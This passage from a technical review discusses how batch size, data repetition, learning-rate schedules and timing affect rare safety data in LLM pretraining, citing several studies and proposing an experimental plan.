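| 474 million | 3.136 | 3.093 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.124 | 2.977 |

All three models did best with batches of around 64 sequences, or 262,144 tokens, and worse with larger or smaller ones. Formulas fitted to single-pass training predicted a best batch size 2.9 to 4.7 times as large for the biggest model. Tuning the batch size also raised the number of useful passes through the data from 8 to 20 for the biggest model and from 40 to 112 for the smallest.

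The largest model eventually had a lower training loss with 512 sequences per batch than with 64, but a higher held-out loss. It had overfitted the repeated text, which agrees with Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues' finding that models recalled repeated books better when trained with larger batches. The danger for safety data is that a model trained with a large batch learns its repeated refusals almost word for word without getting better at refusing new requests.

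Changing how the repeated text appeared recovered some of the lost performance. With 512 sequences per batch, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 3.205 when every pass used identical batches, 3.124 when the software reshuffled the sequences, and 3.064 when it also repacked the documents into new sequences on each pass. With 64 sequences per batch, the losses were 3.011, 2.977 and 2.971. Repacking therefore helped more with the larger batch.

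Despite these results, a frontier developer may still need large batches. Min's extrapolation for a 70-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion unique tokens implies over 22 years of training at the best batch size, and tighter deadlines favour larger batches. Min also found that larger stocks of unique data favour larger batches. The study repeated the whole dataset, so its results may not hold for a few repeated refusals in a batch of fresh web text. Reshuffling and repacking the repeated data is still worth trying because it takes little effort, though its benefit for a small subset is inferred from tests on whole datasets.

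### Safety data from the start or later

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, show that safety data in pretraining can protect a model against later damage. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures, gave them all the same chat and safety training, and then fine-tuned them on harmless maths problems. The attack success rates after the maths training were:

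| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Plus harmful text rewritten with explanations of the harm | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on the most harmful text | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education texts | 20.0% |

With markers on harmful text and a special way of generating answers, the rate fell to 8.4%. Before the maths training, all the models had seemed about equally safe. However, the safety data was not rare. The rewritten text alone came to about 100 billion tokens, and the models trained on 600 billion.

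In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of data but varied when they introduced them. One model received the data from the start, one after 20% of its 600 billion tokens, and one after 60%. The second and third models trained only on safe text until then, and a fourth trained only on safe text throughout.

With ordinary generation, models were safest when the safety data first appeared 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, both right after pretraining and after chat training. After fine-tuning on maths, a start at about 20% was best. The special generation method discards possible continuations when the model is likely to produce the harmful-text marker next. It worked best when the safety data was present from the start of pretraining, apparently because the model needs long training to learn what the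 marker means.

Starting earlier also meant training on more safety data, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge. But the model that started 60% of the way through the run was initially safer than the one that trained on safety data throughout, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. None of the schedules reduced general ability much. Average benchmark scores were 37.2% when the interventions started at the beginning, 36.7% when they started at the 20% point, 35.6% when they started at the 60% point, and 36.1% without them.

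Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller share in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, about 1% of which came from invented documents about AI systems behaving well. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. The documents cut the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on scenarios that no document covered.

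In one variant, the documents appeared only in a final billion tokens of training, where they made up half the text. After chat training, this model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout. The late version used 500 million tokens of documents and the other used about 5.5 billion, so late placement achieved nearly the same result with about a tenth of the data. Without chat training, late placement had the larger effect. These are single pretraining runs scored on two-way choices, but they suggest that a developer with little safety data should save some of it for late in the run.

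### The learning rate and the number of late steps

How well data works when placed late in training depends on the learning rate at that point. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports over 250 runs that fix the amount of special data, usually maths, and vary when it appears. If γ(t) is the special data's share of the batch at step t and the batch size is constant, every schedule has the same total Σγ(t), so a developer can use a low share for many steps or a high share for a few.

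When the learning rate declined throughout, spreading the maths data out earlier gave a lower final loss on maths. This agrees with *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), which found a benefit from mixing ordinary data back in. When the learning rate stayed constant, putting all the maths data at the end worked best. In all 19 of the paper's comparisons, the lowest losses came from keeping the rate high after the maths data arrived and lowering it only over the last 10% to 40% of the period that contained that data.

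The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar interaction. Extra curated data in the last 10% of training helped when the learning rate had stayed constant until then, but slightly hurt when it had been falling all along. The team suspects that in the second case the learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt.

Batch size enters through the optimizer's weight decay. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, tested finished models on every batch they had trained on, to see which parts of training they remembered best. The position of the best-remembered part depended mainly on the learning-rate schedule and on

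τ = B / (η × λ × D)

where B is the batch size, η the peak learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay and D the number of training tokens. This is roughly the fraction of the run over which the final weights average past updates. A larger τ shifts the best-remembered part earlier, up to a limit. To check whether this part was also the best place for special data, they inserted 5 billion tokens of code-rich text into one tenth of a 50-billion-token run, trying all ten positions. In each of three learning-rate schedules, the tenth with the best-remembered batches gave the lowest loss on code.

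If the batch size grows sixfold and nothing else changes, τ also grows sixfold. If the learning rate is scaled up by the square root of the batch size increase, τ grows about 2.4-fold. In either case, the best place for rare data may be earlier in training than it was with the smaller batch. With square-root scaling, multiplying the weight decay by about 2.4 would restore the old τ. Bergsma and colleagues tested the formula by varying batch size, learning rate and weight decay separately, so this correction is well supported for ordinary text but only inferred for safety data.

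Large batches also leave very few steps in a short final phase. Meta tried to improve Llama 3 on school maths by training on suitable problems at the end, which helped the 8-billion-parameter model but not the 405-billion one. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's final phase covered 40 million tokens in batches of 16 million, or about three steps, at a learning rate close to zero. The last billion tokens in the experiment by Tice and colleagues would take only about 11 steps at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's batch size. A developer who saves safety data for the end should count the steps as well as the tokens.

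### Batch size warmup

Some developers start with a small batch and enlarge it during training, because the critical batch size is low at first. Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch whenever the measured critical batch size had doubled, and multiplied the learning rate by the square root of two each time. They trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model this way, increasing the batch from 1,024 to 4,096 documents in two doublings. The model reached a slightly lower loss than the original run with 43% fewer steps.

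Batch size warmup also changes the schedule of rare data. If the share of safety data stays constant, early batches contain fewer safety examples than later ones. If the developer keeps a fixed quota per batch, the share falls as batches grow. Suppose a run uses batches of 1,024 sequences for the first third of its tokens and 4,096 for the rest, with three safety examples in every batch. The first third then has twice as many steps as the rest, so it contains two thirds of the safety examples. MiniMax-01's batches grew eightfold, so a fixed quota would have cut the share to an eighth. The quota should therefore grow with the batch, unless the developer wants most of the safety data early. Batch size warmup has been tested for its effect on average loss, but not for its effect on rare data.

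### A worked plan for two batch sizes

Suppose one training sequence in 4,096 (0.024%) is a safety example. A developer continues training a 1-billion-parameter model on 24.6 million sequences of 4,096 tokens each, or about 100 billion tokens. Safety examples appear 6,000 times in this data. With batches of 2,048 sequences, training takes 12,000 steps, and each batch contains an average of 0.5 safety examples. If the developer instead uses batches of 12,288 sequences, Trinity Large's initial batch size, training takes 2,000 steps and the average rises to three per batch.

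| Choice | Batch of 2,048 | Batch of 12,288 | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | checkpoint after 20% of pretraining | the same | Tested with far more safety data |
| Placement | one example in every second batch | three in every batch | Inferred |
| Examples | 6,000 different ones, loss weight 1 | the same | Tested on search queries and rare classes, inferred for refusals |
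| Peak learning rate | best of three | best of three around 2.4 times the small-batch rate | Tested for average loss |
| Learning-rate decay | last 20% of the run | the same | Tested on maths data |
| Weight decay | usual value | 2.4 times the usual value | Tested on ordinary text, inferred for safety data |

Four variations at each batch size would test the inferred choices:

- random placement instead of the quota
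- 1,000 examples shown six times each, in newly packed sequences
- the same 1,000 examples shown once each, with six times the loss weight
- all 6,000 examples in the last fifth of the run

With three random seeds per setting and a learning-rate search, this comes to about 36 runs. Together they would take a roughly estimated 15,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, less than the 20,000 or so that Tice and colleagues needed for a single model.

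The developer should measure three things:

1. Loss on the rare subset, both for the safety examples used in training and for several hundred unused ones of the same kind. If the first falls much further than the second, the model is memorizing.
2. Behaviour on held-out prompts. These should include harmful requests in new wording, harmful requests disguised as another task, and harmless requests that merely sound harmful.
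3. Retention after further training. Every model should train on the same 10 billion tokens of ordinary text and, separately, on harmless maths problems, with identical settings. The first two measurements should then follow at regular intervals.

Models trained with different batch sizes should have nearly the same loss on ordinary text before the comparison begins. If the large-batch model then refuses fewer new requests but forgets less during further training, it shows the same tradeoff OLMo showed with invented facts, and more safety examples might make up the difference. If it refuses fewer requests and forgets just as fast, the larger batch has only weakened the effect of the safety data. If its loss is higher on refusals held out of training but not on repeated ones, that would suggest memorization, and new examples would help more than further repetition.
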